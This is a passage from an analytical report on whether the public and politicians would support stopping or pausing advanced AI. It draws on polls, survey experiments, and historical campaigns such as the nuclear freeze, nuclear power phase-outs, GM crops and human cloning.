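Five cases can't show which condition matters most, especially since visible harm and an expected end nearly always appear together. The survey experiments are better evidence that perceived danger, duration and other people's participation each matter, because researchers randomly chose which information or policy features each person saw.

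Support for a stop is harder to build because the danger has caused little visible harm. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack. A deadly AI disaster would probably increase support, as nearby deaths did for measures against Covid, but according to the argument that AI could take over, the decisive failure might leave nobody able to respond. If a stop succeeded, people would also not see the danger, and after a few years voters might conclude that there had never been any.

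The end of a conditional pause would be hard to predict, because nobody knows when someone will prove advanced AI safe or whether others will accept the proof. A ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Still, lockdowns were exhausting because they kept people from their friends, schools and jobs. A stop would hardly change most people's days, so they would probably tire of it more slowly than they tired of lockdowns.

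A stop compares best on fairness. Its most obvious costs would fall first on a few rich companies and their investors, whereas the French fuel tax hit commuters directly. This could matter most for poorer people, since the poorest quarter of Alsan and colleagues' respondents were 14 points less willing to sacrifice rights than the richest quarter. The burden would look less fair if it also fell on pensioners or the seriously ill.

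Trust in the government would matter because few voters can judge for themselves whether an AI system is safe. During the pandemic, supporters of the party in power were 4 points more willing to give up rights than other people. American Democrats were much more willing than Republicans, but the gap was smaller among people more worried about their health. A frightening enough incident might narrow the party divide on AI too, though people could see Covid patients in hospital, whereas they would have to rely on experts to tell them what an AI system might do.

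Seeing others make sacrifices too would probably matter even more for AI than it did for Covid or climate. Franzen and Wöhner found that people's compliance depended largely on how they thought others behaved. According to *Trust in the U.S. Government and Its Health Agencies*, Petherick and colleagues found that people kept distancing for longer if they trusted strangers to do the same. Climate policy in one country reduces warming a little, but a stop by every country except one might not prevent an AI takeover at all. Other countries' participation added 6 points to support for a carbon tax, so it may add more than that to support for a stop.

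However, public support might survive a first violation. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019), in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveyed about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. People in both countries cared about what other countries contributed, but they seemed unlikely to turn against the climate agreement if other countries broke their promises. A violation of an AI agreement would be more alarming if it gave the violator a lasting military advantage.

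### Benefits that never arrive

If AI development stopped, much of what people gave up would be future benefits, such as a medicine that researchers would otherwise have discovered ten years earlier. People may accept this more easily than a tax. Research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggests that people mind losing something roughly twice as much as they enjoy gaining the same thing, and most people would experience a stop as a missed gain. French drivers saw the cost of the fuel tax whenever they filled up, but a patient would not know which drug a stop had delayed, so she would find it hard to campaign for it.

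This advantage would be weaker for people who already expect the benefits. A father who has read that AI will soon cure his daughter's disease may feel that a stop takes the cure away. Investors and construction workers who have planned around the growth of AI would also suffer ordinary losses, and would have lobbyists and unions to complain on their behalf.

The advantage could disappear if another country kept developing AI. If Chinese hospitals began using an AI-designed cancer drug that American hospitals couldn't get, American patients would know what they were giving up because of the stop.

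## Earlier public campaigns to halt a technology

In the early 1980s, about 72% of Americans told pollsters that the United States and the Soviet Union should stop building nuclear weapons. The nuclear freeze campaign, which promoted the idea, is the closest American precedent for a public campaign to stop AI, because it concerned a technology that might kill everyone and that a rival country was also building. The campaign won nearly every ballot it contested, but the two governments never agreed to a freeze. European voters had more success against nuclear power, which threatened far fewer people.

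### What the freeze campaign asked for

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, drafted the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which she and several peace groups published in April 1980. It asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Each side would keep the weapons it already had, just as a ban on superintelligence would leave present AI systems in use.

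Some peace groups had wanted the United States to stop alone. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Wittner reports that Forsberg told them most Americans would agree if the proposal covered both countries. The organisers also tried hard to look respectable. They turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis, in the middle of the country.

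In November 1980, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a nuclear weapons freeze. Maar writes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that preferred Ronald Reagan for president, although Reagan wanted more nuclear weapons. In June 1982, supporters of the freeze held a rally in New York that was then the largest political rally in American history. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million, while *Calling to Halt*, a chapter from a history of the 1980s, puts it at about three-quarters of a million.

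### How much support depended on the Soviets

Five polls in 1983 averaged 72% for a nuclear weapons freeze and 20% against, almost the same as six polls in 1982. Some of that support was probably shallow. In a *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, which Maar cites, 60% favoured a freeze but 43% hadn't heard of the campaign for one.

Support also depended on the assumption that the Soviets would not gain an advantage or cheat. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* describes a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72% backed a freeze at current levels, but only 30% would back one that gave the Soviets an advantage. Polls that asked people to suppose the Soviets could cheat undetected also found much lower support. Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a conservative case against the campaign, points out that Americans had opposed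 agreements with either flaw for two decades.

Campaigners knew about this weakness, and the measure they put to Californians asked for a freeze that each side could verify. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* replayed one of their television advertisements, in which an actress asks how the two sides can stop building bombs "if we can't trust the Russians" and answers that their leaders should sit down together and work out a way.

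The advertisement couldn't settle whose nuclear arsenal was ahead. Forsberg thought the two were roughly equal, while Reagan and the Heritage Foundation said the Soviets led. A voter who believed Reagan would think a freeze locked in a Soviet advantage, and support for a freeze on those terms was 30%. The campaign's majority therefore depended partly on a factual claim about secret weapons, which the government was better placed than Forsberg to dispute.

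Americans today seem more willing to risk falling behind a rival than they were in 1982. In the Change Research poll described earlier, most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. But stricter rules are milder than a freeze, and in 1982 the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads aimed at the United States.

### Easy votes and hard ones

Wisconsin voted for a nuclear weapons freeze in September 1982. Nine other states voted on a freeze that November, and all but Arizona supported it. About a third of the American electorate could vote on the question. Nukewatch, an anti-nuclear group, counts about 18 million votes, 60% of them in favour.

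That was a clear win, but support was lower than in the polls. Among poll respondents with an opinion, 78% supported the freeze (72 ÷ 92), 18 points more than the share who voted for it. Part of the gap may be because the ten states and midterm voters differed from the country as a whole. Opponents had also had time to campaign. In California, Reagan said the freeze would expose the country to nuclear blackmail, and the actor Charlton Heston said in an advertisement that the Soviets wouldn't honour it. The measure passed there by only 52% to 48%, and on the same day Californians elected a Republican senator who opposed it.

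Voters gave up nothing by voting yes. California's measure required the governor to write to the president and other federal officials. New Jersey voters could read on their ballot paper, reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, that the referendum was non-binding and that an official would send the results to Washington. The Heritage Foundation argued that many people had used the vote to express a general hope for fewer nuclear weapons. The foundation had an interest in making that argument, but the fall from 72% to 30% suggests it was at least partly right.

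Reagan said that foreign agents had helped instigate the freeze movement. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet direction. Still, 39% of Americans in a poll for Time agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. Some of Reagan's staff were more careful in private. Maar found a White House memo from April 1982 that warned the freeze could crowd out every issue except jobs, and advised against deriding people who might support it on moral grounds. The administration settled on agreeing that nuclear war would be terrible and arguing that American strength was the way to prevent it.

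Congress gave the freeze campaign mostly symbolic support. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one that Reagan preferred. That December Congress held up money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, gave the movement some of the credit. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but it was non-binding and left the US and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. A week later Congress authorised money for the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze in November.

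In March 1983 Reagan offered an alternative to a nuclear freeze: the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield that would stop incoming missiles. He promised safety without trusting the Soviets or giving up a weapon. Voters couldn't know then that the United States would never build the shield he described. Mandatory guardrails draw support away from a ban on more powerful AI in much the same way.

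The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. Maar writes that the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, failed to make arms control a defining issue, and by then Reagan himself was talking about compromise with Moscow. News coverage had also dropped sharply after 1983. Reagan's landslide therefore doesn't show that people had turned against a freeze. Maar puts much of the blame on politicians who endorsed the freeze and then voted for new missiles. A senator could likewise back a resolution against superintelligence and then support subsidies for the companies trying to build it.

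### Whether the campaign changed arms policy

Wittner thinks the campaign largely succeeded. In April 1982, a month after two senators introduced the freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, met Western activists and said he had absorbed some of their ideas. By the early 1990s, Wittner writes, both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons, and had cut their arsenals.

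Other historians doubt that the movement deserves the credit. Hogan, in *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign*, treats the freeze campaign as a success in the media but a failure as policy, and considers accounts of public opinion to be far from reality. Paul Lettow credits Reagan's long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons. When Wittner presented his case at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, a former government historian and a retired arms negotiator broadly agreed with it but disputed important points.

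Reagan's remark to his secretary of state is the best evidence for Wittner's view, because in it Reagan tied disarmament to political pressure. The campaign probably made him more willing to negotiate. But the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles came in 1987, after the movement had dwindled, and it depended on a Soviet leader whom the campaign had no part in choosing. Meanwhile, the United States deployed the MX missile. If a campaign against superintelligence followed the same course, presidents would soon speak more cautiously and a treaty might follow years later, but companies would keep building in the meantime. The world survived that delay with nuclear weapons because nobody used them, whereas according to the argument that AI could take over, building the system may be enough to cause the disaster.

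### Countries that gave up nuclear power

On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on their first nuclear power station, a completed plant at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, a majority of roughly 30,000 out of some 3.2 million votes. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives probably voted against him rather than the reactor. He stayed in office, parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant never opened. Austrians rejected the plant without a famous disaster to prompt them, nearly five months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The ban couldn't protect Austria from other countries' reactors, and fallout from Chernobyl reached it in 1986.

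In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted by majorities of between 70% and just over 80% to repeal three laws on nuclear power, including one that let the government override local councils on where to build reactors. The referendums didn't cover closing existing plants, but the country shut the last of them by 1990. That was fairly easy because nuclear power supplied only about a twentieth of Italy's electricity.

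In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Italians voted on nuclear power for a second time, and 94% rejected a plan to build new reactors. That figure overstates the agreement, because a referendum of this kind counts only if more than half of the electorate votes, which gave supporters of nuclear power a good reason to stay at home. Turnout was about 55%, so just over half of all eligible voters voted against the plan (0.94 × 0.55 ≈ 0.52). The two referendums did not settle the matter for good, and in 2025 the government approved a draft law to allow nuclear power again.

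Germany gave up nuclear power even though its 17 reactors produced over a fifth of its electricity in 2010. That year, Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, with large protests under way and an important regional election two weeks away, Merkel reversed course and shut eight of them. Parliament then voted by a large majority to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

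The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimate that the reactor closures after Fukushima cost Germany between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, or roughly €36 to €96 per person. Most of this is the value of lives lost to air pollution, because coal plants ran more to replace the missing power. The estimate depends on the value assigned to a life and on what would have replaced the reactors, and assuming a faster expansion of wind and solar power would lower it. Families of people who died from the added pollution had no way of knowing that the phase-out was responsible. Serious harm therefore doesn't necessarily produce much opposition, and delays to new medicines caused by a stop to AI may also produce little.

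By 2023 German opinion had turned against closing the country's nuclear plants. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD just before the last ones closed, 59% called the closures wrong and 34% called them right. The government went ahead because the law was already in force and the operators had planned for years to close. A law to stop a technology, if passed at a moment of alarm, can therefore remain in force after it loses majority support.

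Swiss voters treated stopping new nuclear plants differently from closing existing ones, a distinction that matters for AI. In September 1990 they approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants with about 55% of the vote. On the same day about 53% rejected a proposal to phase out existing plants. Some voters must have supported the moratorium and opposed the phase-out, presumably because they wanted no more reactors but didn't want to lose the electricity they already had.

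### Modified crops and cloned people

Much of the opposition to genetically modified (GM) food in Europe came from shoppers and supermarkets. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato paste in 1996, and at first it sold well, partly because it was cheaper. In the same year, after years of saying beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. The disease had nothing to do with GM crops, but many people stopped believing officials who said a food was harmless. American soya then began arriving without labels, with GM and ordinary beans mixed together.

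By the end of 1999 the big British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own brands. This was good business even if only a tenth of a supermarket's customers would shop elsewhere to avoid GM soya, as long as nobody would shop elsewhere to find it. The European Union also approved no new GM crops from 1998 until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. European farmers still grow hardly any GM crops, but they feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soya a year. Resistance was most effective against products that shoppers could identify as GM from the label.

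American voters were less willing to intervene. In 2012 Californians voted on a measure that would only have required labels on GM food. In a September poll, it led by 61% to 25%. Food and seed companies spent about $46 million against it, roughly five times what its supporters spent, and it lost with 48.6% of the vote.

Consumers have less power over AI than over products sold in shops. If a tenth of ChatGPT's users left in protest, OpenAI would lose money, but the rest would stay because they want the product, and OpenAI supplies them directly, so no retailer could withdraw it. AI companies also sell to businesses and can raise money from investors who expect much more powerful systems.

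Governments restricted human reproductive cloning with almost no mass campaigning. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, after 277 attempts. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. Nineteen European countries signed a treaty against human cloning in January 1998, and dozens of countries now prohibit it. Most scientists in the field also opposed it, partly because so many cloned animals died or were born deformed. In 2001 Gallup found that 88% of Americans considered cloning humans morally wrong.

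The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person. Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloned babies, but some members also wanted to forbid cloning embryos for medical research, while others wanted to protect that research. The House passed the broader ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did. Almost nine in ten people opposed cloning a person, yet no law passed when legislators disagreed about what else it should cover. A ban on superintelligence could face a similar disagreement, since its sponsors have already changed their definition once and the bill also covers "precursor" abilities.

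### Five features, with AI in the table

The cases differ in whether people had seen an accident, whether they had a substitute, how many already used the technology, how strong its industry was, and whether one country could get what it wanted by acting alone.

| Case | Visible accident | Substitute | Existing users | Industry | One country alone? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, US | Several with weapons, but no nuclear explosion | Existing weapons | None among the public | Strong, with the government behind it | No | No freeze |
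| Nuclear power, Austria | No major one yet | Hydropower, coal | None | Fairly strong | Mostly | Stopped |
| Nuclear power, Italy | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Oil, gas, imports | A twentieth of electricity in 1987 | Moderate | Mostly | Stopped twice |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Fukushima | Coal, renewables, imports | Over a fifth of electricity | Strong | Mostly | Closed by 2023 |
| GM crops, Europe | None, but a beef scandal | Ordinary crops | Very few farmers | Strong abroad, weaker in Europe | Mostly, within trade rules | Rarely grown, still imported |
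| Human cloning | None in people | Fertility treatment, adoption | None | Almost none | Mostly | Widely banned |
| Advanced AI | Hugging Face attack, no deaths | Present AI systems | Hundreds of millions | Very strong | It can stop its own companies but not the danger | Undecided |

An accident helps a campaign to halt a technology but isn't necessary, as the cases of Austria and cloning show. It isn't sufficient either, since Italy rejected nuclear power after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, while France kept its reactors. A strong industry makes a technology harder to stop, but Germany phased out nuclear power despite having one.

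In every case where people stopped a technology, a substitute was available. Germans still had electricity after giving up nuclear power, and British shoppers could still buy tomato paste made without genetically modified tomatoes. The substitute for superintelligence is the AI people have now, which works well for someone who wants help with letters but is a poor substitute for someone hoping for a cure. People would also keep current AI under a conditional pause, though they would notice that it had stopped improving.

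The freeze differs from the successful cases in the sixth column because Americans would not accept it unless the Soviets froze too. A country that closed its reactors at least removed the risk from those reactors, whatever its neighbours did. If the United States alone stopped developing AI, Americans would still face the whole danger from a superintelligence built elsewhere. AI resembles nuclear weapons much more than nuclear power in this respect, so Austria and Italy are weaker precedents than they first appear.

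### Famous cases and the missing ones

People who argue that societies can hold back a technology usually cite past cases where one did. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), for example, lists biological weapons, nuclear power, human cloning, the editing of inheritable genes, and home genetic tests in the United States from 2013 to 2017. The last was in effect a conditional pause, since the American drug regulator told a company to stop selling health reports and later let it sell some of them once it had shown that they were accurate. But because the list includes only technologies that were slowed down, it doesn't show how often such efforts succeed.

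Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 200 serious campaigns against technologies have succeeded. If writers remember all ten successes but only two of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 83% instead of the real 5%. The features in the table have the same problem. The successes all had a substitute, but many forgotten failures probably did too.

Even among campaigns against nuclear power, failures are easy to find. In 1976 seven American states, including California, voted on measures to restrict it, and all seven rejected them. Swedes voted in 1980 for options that promised to phase it out, and parliament set 2010 as the deadline, but Sweden still runs six reactors. Successes can also be missed, because people forget technologies that regulators or embarrassed scientists abandoned before they had a name. Without a full list of attempts, these cases can show that the public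 can stop a technology, and how, but not how likely it is to do so.

AI also has far more users than any of these technologies had when people stopped them. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. Nuclear power in Germany is the closest comparison, because almost everyone there used some nuclear electricity. But Germans could not tell which of their electricity came from reactors, and they still had power after the reactors closed, whereas daily chatbot users would notice immediately if their chatbot disappeared.

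How much this matters depends on what a law would forbid. A ban on superintelligence would take nothing away from those 800 million people, because nobody uses superintelligence yet. In that narrow sense it resembles the bans on cloning, which also forbade something that did not exist. Stopping all AI would be more like the nuclear phase-out that Swiss voters rejected in 1990. A conditional pause falls between a superintelligence ban and a full stop, and Swiss voters accepted the equivalent for reactors.

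Users also matter even under the narrowest ban, because their subscriptions help make the industry rich. Cloning had no companies with customers to defend it, whereas the companies trying to build superintelligence already sell AI to a large part of the world. They can tell those customers, accurately or not, that the law would threaten the product they use.

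## How a fringe reputation changes the political response

People call a claim fringe when few believe it, but also when those who believe it are embarrassed to say so. Hardly anyone thinks the Earth is flat, so that claim is fringe in the first sense. Having no religion is common but embarrassing to admit, at least for American politicians. Nearly three in ten American adults have no religion, yet almost no member of Congress says the same, partly because candidates expect to lose votes if they do.

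The argument's fourth premise, that a politician can act on the warning without looking foolish, is about embarrassment. Many people may already hold a belief that is merely embarrassing, and they could start speaking up within weeks once somebody respectable does. A rare belief spreads more slowly because campaigners have to persuade people of it.

### From laughter to a Senate bill

On 31 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about AI at a White House briefing. He quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, reports that the press secretary and several other people in the room chuckled. "It sounds crazy, but is it?" Doocy replied. Jean-Pierre said the White House had had a "comprehensive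 blueprint in place" since October, and gave few other details.

The worry was already common among the public. In the polls from May and July 2023 described earlier, most Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation and most voters wanted to slow it down. A Vox writer recalled that slowing AI had been "practically taboo" in the technology industry that March. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the July poll showed that elite and popular opinion diverged. But both polls measured milder views than the one Doocy quoted. Even now, fairly few people are nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity (17% in Public First's September 2026 poll).

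In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Politicians who raised the subject could then cite some of the best-known people in the field. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people respond to such warnings, notes that the subject reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain hosted an AI safety summit that November.

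Critics remained dismissive. The same paper quotes a Washington Post article that traced the idea to "the fringes of tech culture", and a *Nature* editorial that urged people to discuss AI's present risks instead of a future doomsday. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords also said apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and could distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

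By September 2026, a senator could respond openly to being called an alarmist. When Sanders presented his bill to ban superintelligence, he told reporters he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel", Common Dreams reports. That month, after Trump called the danger a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). One of them, Senator John Kennedy, spoke of "The Terminator risk", a comparison people had long used to mock fears about AI.

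The mockery has continued. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, ridiculed that month's protests in San Francisco, in Poland and at an OpenAI office in Bellevue, near Seattle. But a senator can ignore a hostile blog more easily than laughter from the White House press corps.

### Fear of ridicule

A politician who warns of an AI takeover risks her reputation now for a benefit that voters may never see. If she is wrong, opponents can replay her warning for years. She may look foolish even if she is right and the government prevents the disaster, because nothing will have happened.

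In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a group's behavior may not reveal its members' views when each person waits for others to act first. Suppose ten senators privately fear an AI takeover. One will speak out alone, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to a senator who needs nine. All ten eventually speak. If the senator who needed one colleague needs two instead, the first senator speaks and nobody follows, although the ten are just as worried as before. Silence in Congress is therefore poor evidence of what its members believe, and a statement by respected scientists could change what members say much faster than what they think.

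The evidence that ridicule silences politicians on AI is mostly anecdotal. Ordinary people's fear of standing out seems real but weak. In 2018, Jörg Matthes and his colleagues combined dozens of studies and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between believing that others share one's opinion and being willing to voice it. Politicians may be more sensitive because their jobs depend on their reputations.

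### What politicians think their voters want

A legislator may also keep quiet because she wrongly thinks her voters disagree with her. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) used 3,765 surveys of American politicians from 2012 and 2014 to compare their guesses about opinion in their districts with estimates from a large national survey. Across nine issues, politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, by more than 20 percentage points on gun control. Republican politicians whose constituents mostly favoured same-sex marriage thought, on average, that those constituents opposed it by three to one.

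The politicians did have a good idea of which districts were more liberal. But suppose a policy has 50% support in one district and 60% in another, and the local politicians guess 35% and 45%. Their guesses rank the districts correctly, but the politician in the more liberal district mistakes a clear majority for a minority.

Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative group. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted the office of their member of the House of Representatives. *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (2024) found that a majority of 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also thought voters were more conservative than they are. But the researchers report in The Conversation's *Politicians believe voters to be more conservative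 than they really are* that right-wing citizens in those countries were no more politically active than left-wing ones, so unequal contact can't explain the bias there.

Politicians' sources of information and their own opinions may matter more. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018) found that congressional staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information tended to have more skewed perceptions of their constituents. Staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. According to the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, the political scientist Alexander Furnas found the same assumption among government officials, lobbyists and media figures. Elites with different opinions should therefore misjudge the public in different directions.

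No published study seems to have asked politicians how many of their voters would support a pause on AI. The conservative bias gives no clear prediction, because slowing AI divides the parties less than gun control does. Staff who rely on business groups would probably underestimate support for restrictions, and a legislator who finds the idea of a takeover absurd would probably assume her voters agree. A frightened legislator could make the opposite mistake and treat the 63% who see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity as a mandate for a ban, although most voters prefer guardrails.

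Telling politicians what voters want can change how those politicians vote. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, had that effect. The Niskanen Center reports that correcting elites' misperceptions did not change their opinions, but a legislator can vote as her district wants even when she disagrees. Polls showing support for a pause might therefore win votes in Congress without convincing anyone there that AI is dangerous.

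### What voters think of one another

Ordinary people misjudge one another too. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most others don't. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. This kind of misperception can sustain itself, as it can with people's willingness to pay for climate action. A voter who thinks she is alone in fearing AI may not mention it to her friends, who then wrongly assume that she isn't worried.

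Nobody seems to have measured this gap for an AI takeover. A pollster could ask people whether they support a pause, and then what share of Americans they think support one. If most guesses fell well below the true figure, publishing the true figure might make supporters more willing to speak. If the guesses were accurate, campaigners would need another explanation for why worried people stay quiet.

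### Warnings from people who profit

Many of the best-known warnings come from the heads of companies that build AI, which gives listeners reason to be suspicious. A company that says its technology could end the world is also advertising how powerful the technology is, and it may want rules that suit it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, told Vox in 2023 that OpenAI's calls for regulation always included a qualifier, such as a threshold that excluded everything already in commercial use. OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI rules.

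In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, according to a Quinnipiac University poll. Some people also distrust those who have left the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic that month because he thought AI companies were endangering civilisation, insisted that his warning was not a marketing ploy. Some commentators didn't believe him, according to *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, a report on the Polish news site Interia.

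A company's warning can be true even if the company has a motive for giving it, just as an umbrella seller can be right that it will rain. But the motive makes the warning weaker evidence than one from a speaker who lost something by giving it, as Coxon lost a job.

Distrust of AI companies could help or hurt a campaign for a stop. People who think Sam Altman exaggerates the danger to sell chatbots may dismiss it, while those who think he is reckless may want a stop even more. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so distrust has evidently not turned many people against regulating the companies.

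### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction divert attention from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps. One version holds that the warnings increase hype and investment, which distract from present harms. This requires that hype and investment are rising, that the warnings are causing the rise, and that the rise distracts people. Any of these could be false. For example, investment might be rising because AI products sell well. Another version holds that companies steer discussion towards future risks, but the paper notes that their recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms to their brands.

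Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, or read nothing. Participants then rated each kind of harm on measures including how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was, and how much it would matter.

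The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen, but the results were mixed:

| Rating of present harms after extinction headlines | Experiment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February 2024, 3,000 people | Up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
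| How much they would matter | May 2024, 3,000 people | Down 0.42 on a ten-point scale, borderline after correction |
| How much they would matter | June 2024, 4,800 people | No clear change |

The correction accounts for the 69 hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The one result that suggested distraction became borderline after the correction and did not reappear in the larger experiment. Even people who had read about extinction remained more concerned about present harms.

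*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this study to support the claim in its title. The claim seems right about individuals, at least just after they have read some headlines. Institutions have tighter limits, since a committee with time for one hearing on AI can't spend all of it on both extinction and biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also distinguishes individuals from institutions and says the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

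### Whether extreme voices hurt moderate ones

An organisation that wants safety testing may worry that voters will confuse it with people who predict extinction or blockade offices. Sociologists call the more extreme groups in a movement its radical flank. These groups could make the whole movement look unreasonable or make its moderates look sensible by comparison.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the climate change experiment, participants read about a group called Climate Action Today and then about a moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. Some read that Climate Action Today organised peaceful marches, while others read that its activists damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees'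 cars. The researchers separately varied Climate Action Today's demands, from phasing out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years to ending all fossil-fuel use within one year.

Violent tactics reduced support for the violent group but raised support for the moderate one by about a seventh of a standard deviation. This small effect is roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of support to the 56th. The effect was about the same size in the other experiment, on animal rights. Extreme demands made almost no difference to support for the moderates. The violence also did not measurably change support for climate policy in general.

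The design favoured a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them. It also left out opponents who tell voters that the groups are the same. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that such opponents could weaken or even reverse the effect.

Campaigners against AI are mostly extreme in their demands and predictions, not their tactics. If the climate results carry over, someone who predicts extinction does little to help or hurt a group that wants audits. Violence would reduce support for the group that used it without making its cause more popular. Helping moderates would also not necessarily help stop AI development. If calls for a ban made the AI Kill Switch Act look sensible, that bill might pass while companies kept building more powerful systems.

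Protests against AI are still small. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in early 2026, compared with a few dozen at a protest the previous summer, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. No experiment or poll seems to have measured how such protests affect opinion.

### Fear and fatalism

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how people talk about social problems, thinks apocalyptic warnings make people give up. One of the institute's researchers writes in The Contrarian that Americans tend to see AI as either utopian progress or unavoidable apocalypse, and that regulation seems pointless in both cases because the outcome seems inevitable. The institute advises campaigners to explain that people make AI products, that the makers and their data have biases, and that policymakers can restrain companies.

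Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who mentioned *Terminator* and said he could do nothing about AI, fits this description. But most Americans want AI restricted. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, which offered four options for companies, 47% of people wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. These answers don't rule out fatalism, because people can want a policy without expecting to get it.

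Fear may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate the speed of exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they favour warning about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

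Health campaigns have tested frightening messages for decades. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of 127 articles and found that such messages generally change attitudes and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. This supports FrameWorks' emphasis on solutions, but not the idea that fear itself is the problem.

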